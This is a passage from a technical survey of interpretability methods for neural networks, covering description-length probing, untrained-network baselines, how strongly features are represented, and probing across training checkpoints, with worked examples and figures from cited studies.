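*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ),

where *i* runs from 1 to *s* − 1 and *j* runs over the examples in the block after *t*ᵢ. Voita and Titov let the first block be 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount sent at each step.

An invented example has 800 labels and two features, each with two equally common values. For simplicity, each probe is equally confident about every label, and its confidence matches its accuracy *a*. The average cross-entropy loss per label is then −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits.

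| Labels sent | Examples the probe has trained on | Colour: accuracy | Colour: bits | Shape: accuracy | Shape: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 85% | 244 |
| Total | | | 319 | | 617 |

After training on all 800 examples, both probes reach 95% accuracy on new data, so they would tie in an ordinary probing study. But the shape labels take almost twice as many bits to encode, because the shape probe needed many more examples to become accurate. Without a probe, encoding either set of labels would take 800 bits.

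If the receiver had the final probe from the start, sending all 800 labels would take about 229 bits for either feature. The rest of each total, 90 bits for colour and 388 for shape, is needed because the probe has to be learned. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the size of the probe in bits, although the sender never transmits the probe. That interpretation was a heuristic until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that a closely related quantity is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

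In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length separated real from random labels even where accuracy did not. On ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. This is not very surprising, since a vector that ignores context can encode that the word is "run" but not whether it is a noun or a verb in this sentence. Yet the control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173, because the probe had to learn the arbitrary tags word by word. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

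They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained network and 294 with the random one. The random network's error rate was nearly twice as high, but the difference is easier to see in the code lengths. That difference grew for harder features such as phrase type, where the codes were 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

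Description length depends on more than the representation. The length of an online code depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, and also on the number of labels. Two code lengths are comparable only if the labels, blocks and probe are the same.

### Test sets that reward memorisation

The problem may be the data more than the use of accuracy as a measure. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 common probing datasets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, 89.7% of test items had appeared in training with only one label, so a probe could get them right by memorizing that label. In another, the figure was 98.1%.

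They removed these items and scored the probes on the remaining words, which were either new or had had more than one label. On the first dataset, a linear probe now scored 79.7% with pretrained BERT and 25.9% with a randomly initialised BERT. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test sets can largely explain why trained and random networks had seemed so similar, and that ordinary probes can tell them apart once the bias is removed.

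Their own figures support only part of this. The drops in accuracy they report imply that BERT scored about 94% and the random network about 63% before the filtering, so filtering widened an already large gap from 31 points to 54. Voita and Titov's two-point gap is probably also small because their random network kept ELMo's trained embedding layer, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the whole network. Filtering made little difference to some tasks. When a linear probe had to decide whether one word depends grammatically on another, BERT's advantage over the random network was still only about four points.

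Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length is needed for large datasets. A standard approximation for the description length of a simple probe with *k* weights, trained on *n* examples, is (*k*/2) log *n*. This is the same whichever network supplied the vectors, so it would cancel out in a comparison. But the approximation is for large *n*, and the online code includes the extra length from mistakes the probe makes while it still has few examples. Voita and Titov found that this extra length differed greatly between real and random labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their argument is not a general criticism of the method.

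### Current practice

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use all of these checks, though rarely together. Wang and colleagues track selectivity instead of raw accuracy across Pythia's checkpoints, and for features of word sequences they assign the random labels to pairs or triples of words. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code because accuracy depends so much on the probe's setup. *Learning to Read Out* compares its probes with a baseline that has only superficial facts about each token, such as its length and whether it starts with a space. It also replaces the words in each category with random tokens that match them on those facts.

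*Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. Using both controls seems right for most studies because they catch different errors. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

If the probe is selective, the code is short, the text baseline does clearly worse, and the probe could not have memorised the test items, then the representation, rather than the probe or the test set, makes the feature easy to learn. These checks do not settle whether that ease comes from the learner's bias or from the training data, and some of it may not come from training at all. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits to send from ELMo's embeddings and only 294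 after those embeddings had passed through layers with random weights.

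## Comparing the trained network with its untrained state

The simplest way to measure how much training contributes to a probe's score is to run the same probe on the network's initial random weights. A study should report the change from this untrained baseline as well as the final score. A final score of 90% is little evidence of learning if the baseline is 89%.

### Making the comparison fair

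The comparison should use the same inputs, labels and layer for both networks. Each network needs its own probe, because a direction that carries a feature under one set of weights need not carry it under another. If a checkpoint from step 0 exists, as it does for Pythia, it gives the network's actual initial weights. Otherwise, one can draw new random weights using the same initialization scheme, preferably several times.

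The probe's regularisation can distort the comparison. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) probed the vision model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The probe predicted 88% of the variation in position from the trained network and 33% from a random one. But the random network's activations vary less, so its probe needs larger weights, and the penalty on large weights lowered its score. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's score to 66% and reduced the ratio of the trained network's score to the random network's from 2.7 to about 1.4.

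The result also depends on which weights are randomised. Like Voita and Titov, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) randomised only the layers above the trained embeddings. It used Pythia-160M and a probe that predicts where in the world a named place lies. With those layers randomised, the probe still predicted about 38% of the variation in location, which must come from the trained embeddings and the fitting of the probe. The fully trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. This rules out a lucky draw of random weights, but the improvement may still be small, because the standard deviation is tiny when random networks score very similarly. Papers should therefore report the raw difference alongside the standardised one.

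### Why features are readable in a random network

A typical layer multiplies its input vector *x* by a matrix *W* and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Suppose *W* has *m* rows and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*m*. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the average over random choices of *W* is

E‖*Wx* − *Wx*′‖² = ‖*x* − *x*′‖²,

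and with many rows, a single random *W* will usually come close to this average. Inputs that were far apart stay far apart. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that enough of this structure survives the nonlinear steps for one to recover the original data from the network's output. The layers also shrink the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small, so inputs that were already similar end up in tighter groups. A feature that is plain in the input, such as colour in the pixels of a picture, is therefore likely to remain plain.

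Random layers can even make some features easier to read. A wide layer computes many random nonlinear combinations of its input, and a linear probe can often approximate a feature with a weighted sum of them. Kutluozen and colleagues state a theorem that, with enough random units, a linear probe can recover any sufficiently smooth property of the input. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough to recover a point's two coordinates almost perfectly. Real networks may not be wide enough for harder features. In DINOv3, with 768 entries per vector, the positions of the small animals were still much harder to read from the random network than from the trained one.

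Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a similar pattern in LSTMs. A probe for part of speech scored 93.7% on an untrained LSTM and about 97% on the best trained one. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag scored 89.9%. But when they fitted the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network's score dropped to 74.5%, below the baseline's 81.8%, while the trained network still reached 94.8%.

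Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of labels, the probe recovered the neighbouring words from the untrained network and memorised which combinations went with which tag. They tested this by probing for the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. So training had made part of speech easier to read from the network but had removed some information about nearby words. The probe's accuracy on an untrained network therefore depends heavily on how many examples it gets, and a study that reports this baseline for only one large dataset may greatly understate what training did.

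### Enhancement and suppression

The most useful study of how the untrained state relates to inductive bias is by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?* They used two sets of artificial images in which they controlled every feature:

- In the Navon set, many small copies of one letter form a large letter of another kind. The large letter is the image's shape and the small one its texture. There are 3,250 images, with the letters rotated and moved around.
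- In the Trifeature set, each image contains one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. There are 100 versions of each combination, so 100,000 images in total.

Two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, were trained to name one feature while the others varied independently. The test images contained values of the other features that had not occurred in training, such as new shapes for a network that named colours. Linear probes were fitted to the upper layers before and after training.

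Before training, probes could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image with small filters) and from ResNet-50. Shape was the next easiest to decode, and texture was the hardest. On the Navon images, where chance was 4.3%, probes for shape and texture both exceeded 60% accuracy on the same AlexNet layer and reached about 25% on ResNet-50. Accuracy fell across AlexNet's remaining layers but stayed above chance.

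Training raised the target feature's score unless it was already perfect, an effect Hermann and Lampinen call enhancement. The other features became less decodable than in the untrained network but stayed above chance, which they call suppression. Someone who probed only the trained network might find that shape could be decoded from a colour classifier well above chance and conclude that the classifier had learned about shape, when training had removed some of the shape information that was there at the start.

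Training can suppress a feature even when it is partly correlated with the label. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second feature matched the target, from 10% of the images, which is no correlation, to 90%. Training generally made this feature less decodable or left it unchanged, and the effect was about the same size at every level except 90%, where the feature became slightly more decodable than in the untrained network.

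Much of a network's initial state remains after training. Networks that had learned different features resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks, on a measure that compares which images two networks represent as similar.

### Which feature the network prefers

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label perfectly, much like the red circles and blue squares. In both architectures, colour ended up far more decodable than shape, and shape far more decodable than texture, which was also the order before training. The less decodable feature in a pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label correctly.

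This is encouraging for predicting a network's preferences from its initial state, but the evidence from images is limited. It covers two pairs of features, and Hermann and Lampinen inferred the preference from probe scores on the trained networks. They did not test how the networks classified images in which the two features disagreed.

Hermann and Lampinen's other experiment did test behaviour. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a linear classifier could read. The other half contained a hard feature, which depended on whether two entries were equal, so neither entry was informative alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did from 50% to 100%. They then tested a small five-layer network on data where only one of the two features still predicted the label, to see which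 one it used.

When the easy feature was unreliable, the network used the hard one. But it already preferred the easy feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time, giving up accuracy for a feature that was easier to learn. Again, the feature the network preferred after training was the one easier to decode before training. In the runs for which Hermann and Lampinen report untrained results, a probe for the easy feature scored about 75% before training (chance was 50%), and a probe for the hard feature did no better than chance.

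After training, the probe results for the two features differed more. The easy feature could be decoded even when it was useless for predicting the label, but the hard feature could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it. When the network was not using it, a nonlinear probe trained on eight times as many examples as the network recovered little more. Single entries from the hard half could still be decoded, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without combining it.

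If a probe for a feature performs at chance on the untrained network but succeeds on the trained one, that is strong evidence that the network learned the feature. It is not evidence that the learner's bias favours the feature. These networks learned the hard feature when the easy one was unreliable enough, even though their bias favoured the easy one.

There is a plausible reason why the initial state should predict preference. For very wide networks, theory describes training in terms of directions along which the error shrinks independently. The error along direction *i* falls roughly as

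*e*ᵢ(*t*) = *e*ᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢ*t*),

where *t* is training time, η is the learning rate, and λᵢ depends on how the initial network responds to its inputs. If λ is ten times as large for colour as for shape, then by the time the colour error has fallen to 1% of its initial value, 63% of the shape error remains. If colour already predicts the label, little error is left for shape to correct. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that shortcut features, those a network relies on in place of better predictors, have large values of λ. They are learned faster and also contribute more to the final output.

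*Neural Redshift* (2024) adds experimental support by changing the initial state. It used pictures of handwritten digits next to a coloured band, with a label that depended on both. A scaling factor controlled the complexity of the function the network computed with random weights. Networks that started with simple functions learned to rely on the colour, while those that started with functions of medium complexity learned the digit more easily. This shows that different starting points can lead to different preferences on the same data, although the experiment measured the complexity of the initial function and did not probe for each feature.

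### Recent comparisons with random networks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that probes did as well on an untrained network as on the trained one. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested whether probes on brain-scan models could identify the hospital or research centre where a scan came from. The probe scored 0.948 on a pretrained model and 0.956 on an untrained copy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored about 0.95 without any network. Rahbar recommends reporting the untrained network's score to measure what training added, and the raw input's score to measure what the architecture added.

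Rahbar's results also show how noisy the difference between the pretrained and untrained networks can be. With a single split into training and test data, pretraining seemed to help by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons for age, sex and autism diagnosis. Averaged over 50 splits, it helped by that much in only one comparison, and the untrained network was ahead by at least 0.05 in nine.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network trained with a reward for building drug-like molecules. An untrained network with the same architecture gave essentially the same probe scores for every chemical property they tested, and its score for drug-likeness was within 0.005 of the trained network's. They attribute the scores to how the architecture and input describe a molecule's atoms, and no longer treat them as evidence of learned chemistry. The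 trained network may still have learned a good policy for building molecules, but these probes did not measure that.

The untrained baseline is not always so high, and it cannot be guessed from the trained network's score. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested models of electrical brain recordings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one task, BIOT scored 0.836 with pretrained weights and 0.835 with random ones. On another, REVE scored 0.767 with pretrained weights and 0.574 with random ones. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers learned procedures such as addition. Probes could read intermediate results better from these transformers than from a random copy, even before the transformers' own error dropped sharply.

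### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders, which have no labels to memorise, find meaningful directions only in networks that have learned something. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the step-0 checkpoints, and on models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

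To score a direction, a language model reads passages in which the direction is active and writes an explanation. It then tries to use that explanation to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks did noticeably worse in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise, so a word never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell almost to chance.

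In the random networks, the directions tended to be active on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they were active on a wider range of tokens in later layers. The random networks presumably scored so well because an explanation that only has to name a word is easy to write and check.

Sparse structure survives random layers partly because linear maps preserve it. If an input is a sum of a few active directions, *x* = *Dz* with most entries of *z* equal to zero, then *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, so the directions change but the same few entries of *z* are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make data look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. They do not claim that autoencoders on trained models find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

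Other tests separate the two kinds of network better:

- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also got high explanation scores from a random GPT-2, but the directions did not reappear when it trained the autoencoder again with another seed.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual entries of the representations, without an autoencoder, for groups that respond to a single coherent concept. In random versions of three language models, it found one candidate in 600 attempts, and that one was incoherent.

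*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when used for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. This is closer to a control task than to an untrained baseline, because it tests how much the autoencoder had to learn. A good score therefore does not necessarily show that either the language model or the autoencoder learned anything.

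### Reading the two scores together

In this table, "high" means clearly above both chance and any baseline from the input alone. Both scores come from the same layer and the same kind of probe.

| Before training | After training | Most likely reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Training made the feature decodable | Whether the learner's bias favoured it or the data required it |
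| High | High | The feature was available from the start and survived | Whether the network learned to use it or merely kept it |
| High | Low | Training suppressed the feature | Whether it survives in another layer or in a nonlinear form |
| Low | Low | There is no sign that the network learned the feature | Whether the probe missed it |

When both scores are high, a more demanding test is worth trying before abandoning the comparison. Colour was perfectly decodable from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, so accuracy could not have risen however much training strengthened the representation of colour. Training the probe on fewer examples or measuring description length may still reveal a difference, as they did for part of speech.

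## Reading how strongly a feature is represented

Probe accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two features can get the same score even if one takes up far more of the representation than the other. Some researchers therefore also measure a feature's strength. Strength could be a better guide to inductive bias if networks represent more strongly the features they learn readily. Controlled experiments partly support this, but they also show that strength depends on several other things.

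### Variance explained

The usual measure of strength is variance explained, the share of the variation in the representations that is predictable from the feature's value. A probe predicts the feature from the representation, whereas this measure uses the feature to predict the representation. Let *f*ᵢ be the feature's value for input *i*, and *h*ᵢ the representation of that input after subtracting the average representation. One fits a linear regression ĥᵢ = *Wf*ᵢ on some of the inputs and then computes, on the others,

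*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*h*ᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖*h*ᵢ‖².

A value of 1 means the feature determines the whole vector, and 0 means the feature doesn't help predict the vector. For a yes-or-no feature, the regression predicts the average vector of the inputs with the same feature value.

In an invented example, the first entry of a vector is 3 for red objects and −3 for blue ones, and the second is 1 for circles and −1 for squares. The remaining entries vary independently of colour and shape, with a total variance of 10. If both colours and both shapes are equally common and independent, the total variance is 9 + 1 + 10 = 20, so colour explains 45% of it and shape 5%. A linear probe could read both features perfectly. Tripling the second entry would raise shape's share to 32% without changing the best possible probe's accuracy.

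### An easy feature and a hard one

In Hermann and Lampinen's earlier experiments, two features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed this competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by giving each feature its own output. They trained networks with four hidden layers on strings of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one bit, copied into four entries. The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of four other entries were 1, and 0 otherwise.

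The networks learned both features and reached perfect accuracy on new strings. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only around 5%. Usefulness cannot explain the difference, because the networks needed each feature for exactly one output.

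A linear classifier could read the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The networks learned this feature almost immediately, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard feature. Learning the hard feature therefore made the easy one more dominant.

### What makes a feature strong or weak

Networks usually learn easy features first, so the gap might come from the order of learning rather than from difficulty. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy one explained more soon after the networks began to learn it.

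Another cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. Suppose one unit is active when exactly one of the four bits is 1, and another when exactly three are. Adding the two units gives the hard feature, so a linear probe would read it perfectly. But each unit is active for only half of the strings with an odd sum, and the hard feature explains only a third of the two units' variance. The rest depends on whether the odd sum is 1 or 3. Other networks might compute the same feature through different intermediate steps, while all the simple ways to encode a single bit are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

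Lampinen and colleagues replaced the hard feature in the regression with 16 indicators, one for each pattern of the four bits. Any function of those bits is a weighted sum of the indicators, so this measure counts every possible encoding. A large gap still remained when the networks had learned both features together. When they had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished and in some cases slightly reversed. So the gap seems to come from both learning order and the variety of encodings.

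How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature had the value 1 in half of the examples and the other in only 10%. The networks got all four right, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that has the value 1 in a share *p* of the inputs and shifts the representation by a vector *d* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)‖*d*‖² to the variance. That is 0.25‖*d*‖² for the common feature and 0.09‖*d*‖² for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain only about a third as much even if the network encoded both with equally large shifts.

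Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to read strings of letters and report eight features one after another, in an order drawn at random for each of 128 datasets. In the last layer before the output, features the model had to report earlier generally explained more variance.

For English sentences from an artificial grammar, how strongly a feature was represented also seemed to depend on how many possible values it had. The identity of the noun in a given role explained much more variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural. Grammatical number could therefore look weakly represented in a model that handles it well.

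### Exceptions

The preference for easy features persisted across changes of width, depth and activation function, but it could reverse when Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks with dropout. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. With plain gradient descent, they still represented the easy feature more strongly. The reversal under Adam appeared only at the very end of training. Before then, the easy feature dominated even after the network had learned the hard one quite well. Transformers trained on the letter strings kept a more consistent bias with dropout.

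Image classifiers are a more troubling exception. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of network to name the colour, texture and shape of a single object, and both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, but ResNets, which have residual connections, represented shape most strongly. The ResNets represented colour more strongly than shape only briefly during training. Someone who inferred the order of learning from how strongly the trained ResNets represented each feature would therefore have reversed it.

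This preference depended on the dataset too. ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape when the images also contained two irrelevant objects and each feature had only two possible labels.

### Weak features can still matter

To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between its predicted representations with a feature present and absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's representations or subtracted them. Changes along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test string and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. The hard feature's direction worked the same way, except that extremely large changes also disturbed answers about the easy feature. Flipping the answer took smaller changes for the hard feature than for the easy one, because the hard feature's two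 values lay closer together.

Many common tools nevertheless treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which representations vary most, and researchers often look only at the first few. In one of these networks, keeping only the first two components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when at least four components were kept. Each additional easy feature a network had to learn pushed the hard one into a later component.

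Representational similarity analysis, which compares networks by which inputs they represent as similar, has the same problem. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature. Networks that had learned the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. This is another reason to be cautious about the apparent convergence of large models, since their measured similarity might come mostly from simple features that they all represent strongly.

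### Strength in large language models

Raw variance explained is hard to interpret in large language models because one direction can account for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. They trace the direction to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vectors for a few tokens. Earlier work found that these values can be nearly independent of the input.

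Suppose a feature explains 30% of the variance outside the dominant direction and none along it. In GPT-2, where that direction accounts for 97% of the variance, the feature would explain 0.9% of the total. In Gemma-2-9B, where it accounts for 70%, the same feature would explain 9%, so comparing the feature's share of total variance across the two models would be meaningless.

Delisle and Tan encountered this problem when they measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct representations. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They therefore remove that direction before training and evaluating the autoencoder. It makes sense to do the same before measuring a feature's strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token is nearly enough, since the direction's share of the variance then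 falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%.

High variance is a poor guide to importance in these models too. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, restricted GPT-2's middle layers to the eight directions with the most variance. This kept about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441.

The effect of frequency also appears in language models. For *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted artificial tasks at controlled frequencies into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. The models represented a task's features better when the task was more frequent and when the model was larger.

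Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts that models had learned from ordinary text, such as which city is a country's capital. They measured strength by how well a single linear map could approximate the model's computation from subject (France) to answer (Paris), rather than by variance explained. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer had appeared together in training. In OLMo-7B, a relation consistently had a nearly perfect linear map once its subject-answer pairs had appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average, however early in training that happened.

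A model can answer questions about a relation well without having an accurate linear map for it. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map for that relation scored only 44%. Each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training data.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for traces of training order in Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning it on six sets of facts about invented names, one set after another. A linear probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to fit the probe. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

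But a set also looked more recent if the model had trained on it for longer, so its position along this direction doesn't show whether the model trained on it later or for longer. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models with less capacity are more vulnerable to lasting effects of what they learn first.

### Inferring the bias from the strength

In the experiment with the easy and the hard feature, the trained network did show some of the learner's bias. Both features were equally common and useful, and training on them began at the same time, so nothing in the data favored representing one ten times as strongly as the other. That inference depends on knowing how the experimenters built the data. In a network trained on natural data, a weakly represented feature might be complex, rare or learned late, or the network might just have to output it late in a sequence.

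These explanations are especially hard to separate in natural text. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, describes evidence that a language model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. This order could reflect a preference for simple patterns, but it could also reflect frequency, because simpler patterns tend to be more frequent and no triple of words can be more common than the words in it.

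A theoretical result makes the same point exactly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed a simple linear network that learns about objects of two shapes and two colours. They measured whether the step from circle to square has the same direction for red objects as for blue ones. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1, they match perfectly, and a shape probe fitted on red objects should transfer well to blue ones. At the end of training, this cosine is

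α = (1 − √(*rs*)) / (1 + √(*rs*)).

Here *r* is the ratio, in the inputs, of the variation due to particular combinations of shape and colour to the variation due to shape alone, and *s* is the same ratio in the targets. α is 0.6 when *r* and *s* are both 1/4, and also when *r* is 1 and *s* is 1/16, so different data can produce the same final value. The final value does not depend on the size of the initial weights, although that size affects how high α climbs during training.

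Merullo and colleagues were able to roughly estimate frequency from strength. They fitted a model on OLMo-7B that predicts how often an answer occurred in training from how well the linear map works and from the language model's accuracy and confidence. When they applied it to another language model, GPT-J, its estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49% versus 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana's name occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

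Even this limited success required calibration on a model whose training data was known, and it recovered a property of the data, not of the learner. Measuring the learner's bias would require training more networks while changing one thing at a time, such as making a rare feature common or teaching the hard feature first.

How strongly a feature is represented is more directly relevant to the representation's bias. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished networks' representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were only weakly related to the label, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more reliable. The strength of a feature's representation after one round of training can therefore influence whether a classifier learns to use that feature in the next.

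### When the representation hides the computation

A network could in principle use a feature that no ordinary analysis of its representations would find. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the output of each step gives the result that the same step would have produced on the original data. A system that worked this way could use a feature throughout its computation while a linear probe found no sign of it.

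Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) identify another possible constraint, robustness to noise in the weights. They prove that two-layer linear networks can compute similar functions with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. Robustness to noise in the weights ties the representation to the task, whereas good generalisation and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

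Lampinen and colleagues still see value in analysing representations. The easy feature that such analysis finds does affect what the network does, and networks that share it look similar because they share part of their computation. But they worry that researchers will keep finding the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much. Interventions alone don't solve this, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools, and a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of another. They recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the representations behind each part of it. In the network with two outputs, this would quickly show that the easy feature, though strongly represented, cannot explain the answers about the hard one.

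## Repeating the probe at checkpoints during training

If checkpoints exist, a researcher can run the same probe on each one and see directly how a feature developed during training. Lampinen and colleagues' ResNets learned colour before shape, which nobody could have told from the finished networks.

### The procedure

1. Choose checkpoints densely early in training and sparsely later, because most of the change comes early. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, saved small transformers every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 steps up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 steps after that. Include step 0, which gives the untrained baseline.
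2. Fit a new probe at every checkpoint, using the same inputs, labels and layers each time.
3. Take the probe from one checkpoint and apply it, unchanged, to the others.
4. Plot both sets of scores beside the training loss and a test of the behaviour that the feature should support.
5. Repeat all of this on networks trained from other random seeds.

If the first checkpoint comes too late, probing can miss the learning altogether. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used MultiBERTs, a set of BERT training runs with public checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint after initialisation was from step 20,000 of 2 million and already held nearly as much information about many features as the final model. They therefore reran the early training steps and saved 29 more checkpoints per run.

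The overall loss is a poor guide to when a network learned something, because it averages over all the network's predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a more specific measure, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from more context. This measure changes abruptly in a narrow window of training, while the overall loss shows only a small bump.

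Researchers who can't afford to train a language model themselves can use one of several open families:

- Pythia has 16 models with 154 checkpoints each. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs, which brings five of the sizes to ten seeds each.
- MultiBERTs has 29 checkpoints from each of five seeds, in addition to the early ones that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues released.
- OLMo has checkpoints from pretraining and from post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.
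- Apertus-8B has pretraining checkpoints up to step 2,627,000.
- BLOOM, a large multilingual model, has public checkpoints too.

### What refitted and fixed probes measure

A probe refitted at each checkpoint measures how well the best boundary for that checkpoint separates the feature's values. Keeping the probe fixed instead tests whether a boundary from one checkpoint still works at another. The results can differ because training may move a feature to a new direction without making it harder to read.

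In a hypothetical example, a yes-or-no feature shifts the representation by +2 or −2 along one direction, and everything else adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If training then rotates the feature's direction by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the old probe is right with probability Φ(2 cos θ).

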